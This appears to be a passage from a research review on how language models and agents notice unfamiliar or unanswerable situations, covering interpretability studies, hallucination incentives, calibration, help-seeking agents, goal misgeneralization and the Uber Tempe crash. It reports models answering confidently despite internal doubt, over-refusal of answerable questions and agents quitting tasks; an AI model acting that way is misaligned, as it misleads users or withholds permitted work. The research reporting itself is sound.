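Models can also detect a problem without reporting it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable. Obedience therefore seems to explain most of the errors in easy arithmetic with a strict format, while failure to notice the problem seems to play a larger part when the wrong options are plausible.

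### What the extra option does for the model

When a designer includes "none of the above", they have already considered that the list might be incomplete, and the model only has to judge whether it is. The option works like the philosophers' catch-all, and some robot designers similarly add "an option not listed" to a robot's choices. Without it, the model has to detect unprompted that the list is incomplete, which the video models almost never did.

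Adding a "none of the above" option to every list is easy, but it doesn't guarantee good results. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini was right 49% of the time when the option read "None of the options are correct" and 38% when it read "Answer not found". Choosing the option also doesn't identify the missing answer. Language models can sometimes supply that answer, so Góral and colleagues also gave credit for a correct sum that was not on the list.

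## Internal signs of unfamiliarity in language models

A model's replies only partly show whether it detected a problem before answering, so some researchers have looked inside language models for a signal of unfamiliarity. They mostly ask about people, films and places, because it is easy to find or invent names that a model can recall nothing about.

### Latents for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They had the models complete statements about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

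A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. Ferrando and colleagues analysed these lists with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds each list as a sum of a few patterns, called latents, from a large dictionary. Latents often match recognizable concepts. For each latent, they measured how often it was active at the end of known and unknown names, and subtracted one rate from the other. A latent active on 70% of unknown films and 10% of known ones would score 0.6 for films. They ranked the latents by their lowest score across the four kinds of name and chose those at the top, which ruled out any that distinguished known from unknown names only for films.

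The best "unknown" latent is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and the best "known" latent is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". The labels depend on what the model got right, so the latents indicate whether the model can recall facts about a name, not whether the person or film exists.

To test whether the latents affect replies, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of the smaller model by adding a latent's pattern to its internal numbers at the end of the name and of the question, at about twice the size of the numbers already there. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the "unknown" latent raised the refusal rate to almost 100%, while adding the "known" latent lowered it slightly. The "unknown" latent also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player, and the "known" latent made it invent facts about a player who does not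 exist. Preventing the model from producing the "unknown" pattern anywhere greatly reduced refusals.

The latents came from the base model, which had only learned to predict text, yet they affected whether the chat version refused to answer. Ferrando and colleagues infer that later training reused an existing signal. In another small Gemma model, they found a latent that tended to be more active before wrong answers than right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. They excluded refusals from this test, so the model had answered every question, even when the latent was active.

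### A default refusal that familiar names suppress

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, developed attribution graphs, which trace how a model's internal features contribute to a particular word in its reply. A feature here is a pattern of activity with a recognizable meaning, much like a latent. In a companion study, Anthropic researchers used these graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models.

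When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologized and said it could find no record of him. In the graph, the apology came from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant switch this group on, so refusal seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names increase the group's activity. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the refusal, and Haiku answered "Basketball".

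When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions that worked were usually far stronger than the features' natural activity. The graph therefore probably captures only part of the mechanism.

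The same circuit may explain some fabricated answers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known name" and "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough led to a refusal. Haiku declined the same question about a less famous researcher. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to prevent a refusal, although the model could not recall a paper of his. This is one case, and the researchers chose examples where their method gave a clear picture.

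### Answering despite the signal

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) found a sharper contrast between detection and behaviour. A simple linear classifier using the internal numbers of a small Gemma 2 chat model perfectly separated 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", from 50 about real ones. In a similar set of questions, the model made up answers to about 70% of those about invented things. The classifier may have responded to odd spelling, although one part of the model also separated obscure real names from common ones almost perfectly.

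Galeone and colleagues compared the pattern that distinguishes invented names with the pattern that produces a refusal, and found that the two were nearly perpendicular, at about 83°. This angle is weak evidence by itself, because almost any two directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and they found that it does not predict whether steering will work. Their interventions are more informative. Adding one version of the detection pattern only partly reduced inventions, and adding another increased them. Turning the pattern 15° towards refusal raised the refusal rate for plausible fabrications, such as the "Treaty of Valmora", from 13% to 60%, with false refusals of about 2%.

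Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked beyond names. They gave ten models questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that lacked the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed. Before each model wrote anything, they took the highest logit of any token that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest logit of any token that could begin an abstention. A positive difference means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

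The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues traced the difference to a median of 5% of each model's components. Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and often too weakly to outweigh them. Moderately amplifying the later components reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models tried to answer from 30% to 20%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined to answer from 32% to 42%.

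Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the signal is present and that the models answer because the correction is too weak. An AUROC of 0.81 does not establish this for any particular question, since the signal may have been absent in some of the 27%. But a small network trained on the same components' contributions made the right decision 12 percentage points more often than the models did, so those contributions contained at least some information that the models did not use.

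Sometimes the conflict is visible in the reply itself. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models by asking them for code that was theoretically impossible or relied on things that don't exist. It reports that the three models with the fewest failures acknowledged a problem in 29% of those failures before going ahead anyway, compared with 4% for the two oldest models.

### Whether the model uses the latents

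Steering shows that a latent can change a reply, but strong enough steering may work through parts of the model that the latent does not normally affect. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this objection on the two latents from Ferrando and colleagues. They reproduced the original results. Both latents separated known from unknown names, and steering with the "unknown" latent raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions.

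Setting the latent to a high value within its natural range, only at the end of the name, raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Setting it to the much higher value that steering produces raised abstention by 12 points.

Che and Li also paired questions about known and unknown names and copied internal values from one to the other. In Gemma, abstention was 28 points higher for the unknown names. If a latent caused this gap, copying its value from an unknown name into the question about a known one should reproduce it, and copying in the opposite direction should remove it. They did the same with a broader pattern, the average difference between the internal numbers for known and unknown names:

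| What they copied | Share of the gap reproduced | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, "unknown" latent | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma, "known" latent | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma, broader pattern | 27% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, broader pattern | 89% | 7% |

Neither latent had any effect clearly different from zero. The broader patterns had much larger effects, so familiarity does seem to influence abstention, though not mainly through the latents that Ferrando and colleagues identified. The two models also differ in ways that nobody has fully explained. Che and Li cite a replication by Vicentino on a Qwen model, in which steering a single feature did not improve calibration and removing several features increased fabrications.

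Changing a pattern at a single token can understate its role. Che and Li found that removing a pattern for refusing instructions lowered refusals by 5 points when they removed it at one token and by 45 points when they removed it throughout the model. Ferrando and colleagues removed their "unknown" pattern throughout the model, which may be why they saw a large effect. The objection also applies to the Anthropic study, since most of its interventions needed unnaturally strong changes.

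### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain hallucination without relying on any particular circuit. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues first consider the base model, which cannot work out a birthday it has never encountered because birthdays follow no pattern. Using the Good-Turing estimate, they expect that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Their theorem assumes that the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated, which ordinary training on text encourages. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to every question outside a fixed database, but it would then no longer match the text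 it was trained on.

The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the guesses. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so even a 1% chance is better than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. A developer who selects models by these scores will favour models that guess.

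They propose that tests state a confidence target *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns more than abstaining only if:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0, which means *p* > *t*

With a target of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so a guess that is 80% likely to be right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average. This is the earlier example of Chow's reject rule with one point added to every outcome.

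The calculation proves that guessing is the best strategy on such tests, but it does not measure how much of models' actual guessing comes from this incentive. Models differ widely in how willing they are to refuse, which suggests that training matters. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked models to identify people and found that some often refused when the name was obscure, while others always produced a confident biography.

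Changing the scoring may not be enough. Kim and Jung found that varying the stated penalty had little effect on wrong choices. A model can also learn to refuse too often. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a test in which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest error rate on the questions it attempted, but refused 57% of the questions that had answers.

### Answer probabilities before and after post-training

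A model needs a usable estimate of *p* to follow such a rule. The obvious candidate is the probability it assigns to its answer. This probability is calibrated if, for example, 80% of answers assigned 80% probability are right.

Base models often meet this standard, but post-training, which turns them into assistants, tends to worsen their calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports the same decline for open-ended questions, measuring confidence by sampling several replies and grouping them by meaning. Asking a model to reason step by step also broke calibration.

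*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2025) reports that 15 chat models were consistently miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions. In a 2024 version covering 14 of these models, they were mostly overconfident, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated.

Although post-training had distorted the probabilities, they could still help separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives 90% to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 85% would catch all its errors. In the 2024 tests, Plaut and colleagues found that the AUROC for this task ranged from 0.52 for the least accurate model to 0.86 for the most accurate, GPT-4 Turbo. They then used 20 labelled questions to choose a threshold below which a model would abstain, and this improved scores on a test that penalized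 wrong answers but not abstentions.

### Unfamiliar names and inadequate categories

The signals for unknown names respond to something in the question, such as the name "Michael Batkin", so they don't respond to a missing category. In the video test with the Christmas decorations, the list left out the right genre and contained only familiar ones, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar names would have had nothing to flag. Similarly, the man who never considered a driveway regulation knew what cities, driveways and regulations were.

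Conversely, a model may have no information about Michael Batkin even though its list of sports includes the one he plays. Adding more sports to the list would not supply the missing fact. Ferrando and colleagues caution that the awareness they found may be specific to recalling facts.

Plaut and colleagues found that a model's confidence, measured by its answer probabilities, helps to predict whether it chose the right answer, but their questions always included the right answer among the options. In the video tests, confidence gave little warning when the right answer was missing.

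Nguyen and colleagues come closest to testing the broader ability, because their questions could be unanswerable even when every name was familiar. But they tested whether a model had enough information to answer a question. A doctor can have every test result and still be choosing from a list of diagnoses that omits the patient's disease. To find an internal sign of that problem, researchers would have to remove the right category while keeping the evidence for it, and none of these studies did that.

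## Agents that must notice unfamiliar situations while acting

A classifier that labels an airplane as a cat can still label the next picture correctly, but an agent (a system that chooses a series of actions in pursuit of a goal) has to continue from the situation its mistake created. Wray, Jones and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, point out that a single failure can destroy an agent or damage its surroundings, so it may not get a second try at an unfamiliar situation.

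### What acting adds

Small errors also build up. If each step of a task goes right 99% of the time and one failure ruins the task, an agent completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Unfamiliar surroundings make this worse, because each error can take the agent further from anything it trained on. *RoboQuest* (2026) tested the robot control model π0.5 in kitchens whose styles, materials and mechanisms were absent from its training data. The model got an object out of a puzzle box in 2% of attempts and never completed any of the other tasks. Minor errors accumulated, and the robot then repeated the same movements or idled until time ran out.

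An agent can also face an unfamiliar situation when everything it sees is familiar. For example, a door that has always opened from both sides might now lock behind a robot, and every image would look familiar until the robot tried to leave. What counts as success may also have changed, or the agent may be able to take an action it does not know about.

Wray and colleagues give three examples from driving. A car trained on roads with speed limits below 100 mph may have to drive much faster; it can represent the scene but has no experience of driving at that speed. A lane-following system that has never encountered snow receives images with the information it needs, but its designers gave it no feature for snow. Near a volcano, a car whose sensors cannot distinguish lava from rock will plan the same manoeuvre around both, and no novelty score computed from those sensors could flag the lava.

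Experimenters struggle to define what an agent's detector should detect. With a classifier, they can hold back some classes from training and treat them as unknown, but Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, find no equally clear definition for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They add that an unfamiliar situation need not be unsafe, since the agent may cope with it. In their experiments, harmless and harmful novelties were hard to tell apart, and standard tests could be misleading about a detector, depending on how the tester defined "unknown".

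### A coin in the wrong place

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. Its best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the far right, so getting the coin and going to the right-hand wall earn the same reward. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent jumps over it and continues to the wall.

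Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a detector could make this agent ask for help in time. The helper was a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. They began with five measures of how uncertain the first agent was about its next action, such as the probability of its most likely action. The agent always did better when it asked for help at high uncertainty than when it never asked. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin.

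Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a standard anomaly detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to a single point and flags those that land far from it. It did better than the uncertainty measures when it used the agent's internal features, but only slightly better with the raw images. They also had the agent ask for help at random moments. For the same number of requests, random asking clearly beat the uncertainty measures and did about as well as Deep SVDD. Random asking probably worked because it spread the requests over the whole level, so the helper sometimes took over before the agent reached the coin.

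Trinh and colleagues showed that much better strategies exist by training two controllers directly on the altered levels, which a designer could not do for an unforeseen change. Both far outperformed random asking. The controller that used raw images asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that used the agent's internal features asked less often when a coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all, because the agent could earn the reward just by running right. The network whose features did not separate dogs from cats had the same problem.

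*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and robot arm tasks. It compared 23 methods, and none was best in more than three environments. Asking for help at random, at a frequency tuned in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Uncertainty measures significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments, although Deep SVDD had done better in CoinRun. A designer therefore cannot choose a detector based on results from one game.

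Danesh and colleagues found that choosing thresholds using the real test conditions hardly improved results in most environments, but replacing the methods with controllers trained under those conditions produced large gains in ten environments. They conclude that a rule of the form "ask when this number crosses a threshold" is too simple.

On CoinRun and a maze game, a simple rule of asking for help after a long time without solving the level worked better than sophisticated detectors, according to Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. In the maze game, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains, designers can confine a piece of cheese to one corner during training, so a mouse may learn to seek the corner instead of the cheese. The rule does not need to represent coins or cheese, because a lack of success is evidence of a problem whatever the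 cause. But it requires a task with a usual duration, and the agent may do something it cannot undo before it asks for help.

### Failed predictions and stalled progress

An agent with a world model, which predicts the result of each action, can notice a changed rule when a prediction fails. *Twin* (2026) describes an agent that plays an unknown game by writing a program to simulate it, then planning inside the simulation. If the real game departs from the simulation, the agent repairs the rule that failed and keeps its tentative guess about the goal. If every move goes as predicted but the level does not end when the agent reaches the supposed goal, the error is in the goal rather than the rules, so the agent discards that goal and looks for another.

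The type of failure shows what to revise, which a novelty score cannot do. A CoinRun agent with such a model would discover at the right-hand wall that it had the wrong goal, but only after jumping over the coin.

SAIL-ON, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, tested agents in simulated worlds that changed without warning. Such a test has to measure how long an agent takes to notice a change as well as whether it notices, because an agent that notices a new rule in its fiftieth game has played 49 games as if the old rule still applied. Wray and colleagues discuss two designs, one by Mohan and colleagues and one by Goel and colleagues, in which the agent first works out how an observation conflicts with what it knows and then chooses a response, such as making a new plan or updating its world model. Wray and colleagues object that this choice depends only on the type of novelty,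 so an agent would respond the same way whether it had a second or an hour to spare.

Robot designers have built detectors for stalled progress. Sentinel, the method in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), runs two checks. One adds up the differences between the robot's successive action plans and raises an alarm if its behaviour becomes erratic. The other gives a vision-language model a video of the attempt and a description of the task, and asks whether the robot is making progress. The second check is necessary because a robot can do the wrong thing consistently, as the CoinRun agent does.

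*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) instead reads a progress signal from the robot's internal features. Its detector was trained only on familiar runs, but its AUROC was between 0.95 and 0.98 when the researchers added noise, blur, colour changes or obstructions to the camera images. These figures use the highest score in each run, which may come after the robot has gone wrong. At individual decision points, the AUROC was 0.75 for colour changes and 0.80 for obstructions, and another detector trained on examples of disturbed runs did better on both. Altering the images is also a form of covariate shift, so the results provide little evidence about whether the detector would notice new rules or goals.

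### Asking, backing out and quitting

KnowNo, a 2023 method for robots that plan with a language model, uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask for help. The language model proposes several next steps, and the list includes "an option not listed here". KnowNo then removes options that fall below a plausibility threshold, which it sets using tasks with known answers. If one step remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person. A robot told to fetch "the cup" from a table with two cups would keep both options and ask which one.

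The extra option is like the joker in the insect example, and it depends on the language model giving it enough probability when it is correct. If the model gives it too little on the calibration tasks, the threshold becomes more lenient and more options pass it across all tasks, so the robot keeps its guarantee by asking for help more often. The guarantee also assumes that later tasks resemble the calibration tasks.

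*When Environments Shift* (2026) relaxes this assumption for robots that plan paths around moving obstacles. A diffusion model generates examples of how the changed environment might look, and the method adds a safety margin for the remaining difference. In simulations, it maintained its guaranteed safety level in environments both seen and unseen during training. But the designer must choose a parameter in advance to describe the change. The method also does not yet cover changes that the robot causes, such as people altering their path because it is approaching.

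A robot can also try to return to a familiar place. When the navigation robot in *InFeR* (2025) detects an unfamiliar region on one side of its camera view, it turns the other way. If the region is straight ahead, it replays its recent actions in reverse, which is sensible for a robot on wheels but doesn't work if the way back is blocked. It calls for help only after a set number of failed attempts.

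For software agents, the equivalent of stopping is to quit the task. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language-model agents 144 tasks with simulated tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. Every instruction was harmless but left out something important. For example, one instruction was to give "Alice Smith" access for a delivery, without making clear which person was meant.

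Telling the agents that they could quit if they wanted to raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. A longer instruction said that they *must* quit if they could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. This raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The averages conceal large differences between models, as these examples show:

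| Model | Tasks it quit | Safety without and with the longer instruction | Helpfulness without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01, 2.22 | 1.05, 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89, 1.87 | 1.16, 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 0.85, 1.14 | 1.06, 1.12 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78, 2.11 | 1.96, 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45, 0.41 | 0.78, 0.81 |

Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. Most of the open models rarely quit and became slightly more helpful, so the overall average partly hides the proprietary models' loss of helpfulness. Helpfulness also had little room to fall, since the agents averaged only 1.0 out of 3 without the instruction. More importantly, Bonagiri and colleagues used only tasks designed to be risky, so the experiment does not measure how often the agents would abandon ordinary work. The difference between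 the two instructions is the firmer result. It matches results from multiple-choice tests, where models reject a faulty list much more often if the instructions describe when to do so.

Designers might train an agent to fall back safely, but it is hard to decide how large the reward for falling back should be. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a maze experiment in which an agent received a fixed reward for retreating to a safe square instead of heading for the goal. With a reward of 0.1, the agent stopped retreating and made many errors. With 0.3 or more, it always retreated and never reached the goal. With 0.2, which was close to its initial success rate, it sometimes reached the goal but stopped improving.

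Chow's reject rule explains this pattern. If reaching the goal earns 1 and failing earns 0, retreating is the better choice whenever the agent's chance of success is below the reward for retreating. Early in training that chance is low almost everywhere, so an agent offered a large reward for retreating learns to give up before it has learned the task. One remedy is to start with a small reward for retreating and raise it as the agent's success rate improves.

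### Learning with a mentor

Most learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) drop this assumption in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step, their agent either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what to do. Each step's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these payoffs is the chance of avoiding it altogether. With a 0.1% risk at each step, the chance of catastrophe over 1,000 steps is 63%.

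The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all *T* steps minus the agent's own. Plaut, Zhu and Russell require this regret to approach zero as *T* grows. The usual standard, that the *average* loss per step approaches zero, would be far too weak. An agent with an extra risk of 1/√*T* per step would meet it, but with 10,000 steps that risk is 1% per step, which makes catastrophe almost certain. The share of steps on which the agent asks for help must also approach zero, so that it becomes self-sufficient.

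The agent never observes the payoffs, so it needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to new situations. The theory assumes "local generalization":

|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × ‖*x* − *x*′‖

Here μ is the payoff, π(*x*) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, and *L* is a constant that the agent does not need to know. In words, an action that the mentor chose in a similar situation is almost as safe as the one the mentor would choose now.

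Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, an agent that can ask a mentor for help must either keep asking at a constant rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The mentor could follow a different rule in each of many small regions of the space of situations, so advice about one region would not help the agent in the others. The agent can avoid both outcomes if it knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's and has limited complexity. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are not too concentrated in a small part of the space. For an arbitrary sequence of situations, the set must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement.

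In that model, the agent and mentor are always compared on the same sequence of situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which each action affects which state comes next. The agent's regret and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, even though some actions are irreversible.

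Both results rely on a distance measure that reflects what matters for safety. Two CoinRun scenes that differ only in the coin's position could have zero distance between them in the agent's own features, even though the mentor would act differently in each. Local generalization would then fail, and the agent would have no reason to ask the mentor for help.

### Learning with only a safe fallback

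For cases where no mentor is available, Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that can only act or abstain. Abstaining always earns zero and provides no information. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that acting is worthwhile in one fully familiar situation, and it measures how unfamiliar another situation is by its distance *d* from that one. The reward for acting changes at a limited rate with distance. If acting earns 1 in the familiar situation and the reward changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, acting elsewhere earns at least 1 − 0.5*d*.

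Liaw and Plaut first prove that caution is necessary. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite, an agent that always acts on the first round can have infinite expected regret. Standard algorithms take this risk when they begin by trying every option once.

They also prove that caution cannot always succeed. Suppose an agent faces 100 situations, all 100 units away. Acting might earn 1 each time or lose 49 each time, and abstaining doesn't reveal which. If the two are equally likely, an agent that never acts has an expected regret of 50, and one that ever acts has an expected regret of at least 24.5. This minimum regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the agent cannot overcome it by learning.

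When situations come from a fixed source, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm whose average regret approaches zero. It acts only within a trusted distance of the familiar situation, and only where earlier results have not shown that acting is harmful. The trusted distance grows with the planned number of rounds. The regret bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions, so it is informative mainly for low-dimensional inputs. The algorithm is given the distance *d*, but a robot would have to estimate it with one of the imperfect novelty scores.

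### Reinforcement learning with growing awareness

These theories let an agent learn to act in unfamiliar situations, but every situation belongs to a space the theory describes in advance. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, model an agent that reaches a state it has never represented. They compare the agent to a spacecraft that has explored only its home planet.

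The agent learns over many episodes, each starting from the same known state. For every state on its list, it keeps estimates of the reward it can still earn from there, along with an upper bound. When it reaches a state that isn't on the list, it adds that state after the episode and gives it the average of the known states' values. Zhu and colleagues choose the average because the agent has no information about the new state, but this choice is still a substantive assumption about the unknown, like the even division among Jan's possible politics.

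The assumption matters because the learning algorithm is optimistic, choosing actions by their upper bounds. If a good state's bound is below its true value, the agent may avoid that state and never discover the error. Suppose three known states have true values of 8, 5 and 2 and upper bounds of 9, 6 and 3. A new state gets a bound of 6, which is valid if the state's true value is 4 but too low if it is 7.

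The "homeland" condition excludes the second case by requiring that, with high probability, no undiscovered state be worth more than the average known state, which here is 5. The average of the upper bounds is at least as high as the average of the true values, so the new state's bound is then also valid.

Under this condition, Zhu and colleagues prove that total regret, here the reward lost compared with the best policy, grows no faster than:

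√(*H*³*SAT*) + *H*⁴*SA* + *H*²*S*√*T*

ignoring constants and logarithms. *H* is the number of steps in an episode, *S* the number of states, *A* the number of actions and *T* the number of episodes. The original algorithm, which knows every state from the start, has the first two terms. The third term is the price of starting with an incomplete list. It also grows with √*T*, so average regret per episode still approaches zero, and Zhu and colleagues call their bound comparable with the best existing ones. The extra cost can nevertheless be large. With 10 steps, 100 states and 4 actions, the third term is about 16 times the first, however many episodes there are.

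An optimistic starting value would be dangerous if a new state could be a cliff edge. In this model, an agent that falls loses at most the rest of the episode and then returns to the start. Liaw and Plaut's agent may suffer unlimited losses, so it has to treat unfamiliar situations cautiously instead.

The model also assumes that the agent recognizes a new state on arrival, and it only describes what to do next. For a learned system, recognizing the new state is the hard part. The algorithm just checks whether the state is already on its list, which is easy for numbered squares on a board. But a robot's camera almost never produces the same image twice, so an exact comparison would make nearly every moment a new state. The robot must therefore decide which images show the same state, and it can mistake a new state for an old one, as the CoinRun agent does with a misplaced coin.

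### Learning from an expert what is missing

*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) allows for new states that look familiar to the agent. The agent describes each state by a set of variables, but it may be missing some of them, and it may also be unaware of some actions. In the paper's example, an agent prescribes a drug without knowing about a genetic trait that makes the drug harmful. Patients with the trait look like any others to this agent, so it cannot recognize an unfamiliar state when one arrives.

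An expert supplies the ideas the agent lacks. The expert mostly lets the agent learn alone, and offers unprompted advice only if enough time has passed since it last gave any and the agent is doing badly or taking too long to finish. The advice takes the form "in the last step, it would have been better to do this instead". If it mentions an unknown action, the agent learns that the action exists. Now suppose the expert prefers different drugs for two patients whom the agent cannot tell apart. Innes and Lascarides assume that the expert is never wrong, so the patients must differ in some way that the agent does not represent. A novelty score based on the known variables could not detect that difference.

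An earlier version, *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018), uses the example of an agent that grows barley. After a deformed harvest, a neighbour explains that a fungus caused it and that fungicide would help. The agent adds both ideas to its model and changes as little else as possible, in the spirit of reverse Bayesianism. It can infer that it never applied fungicide in earlier years, but not whether those crops had the fungus. In simulations, such agents learned the best policy even though their initial models lacked variables that the policy depended on. Innes and Lascarides obtained similar results for tasks with many steps, and found that agents learned faster when they kept earlier knowledge after a discovery.

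The guarantee depends on an expert who knows the complete decision problem and is always right. If the neighbour had never heard of the fungus either, the agent would have kept adjusting its seed and fertilizer.

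## Records from systems in use

Crash investigations, recall notices and company filings describe inputs that nobody chose for a test. Engineers often learn about these inputs from the damage they cause, whereas experimenters know their unknowns in advance. The records mostly cover failures that hurt someone or blocked a road, so they are better evidence of how systems fail than of how often. They contain no count of the novelties a system missed without consequence. The system's own logs may not help, because object detectors often overlook unfamiliar objects and, as Ilyas and colleagues point out, leave no sign that they missed anything.

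### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the car's decisions from its data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

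The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant an unknown object. It predicted each object's movement using the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its label. For example, it usually predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. But the "other" label had no goal, so the software treated these objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

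The woman was walking steadily towards the car's lane the whole time:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
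| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because its design did not account for people who cross away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted her path from her speed only if it had labelled her a pedestrian for long enough.

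The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to avoid violent braking for false alarms. The software was also designed to brake hard only if that could prevent a crash, not just make it less severe, so after the delay it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking at her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor.

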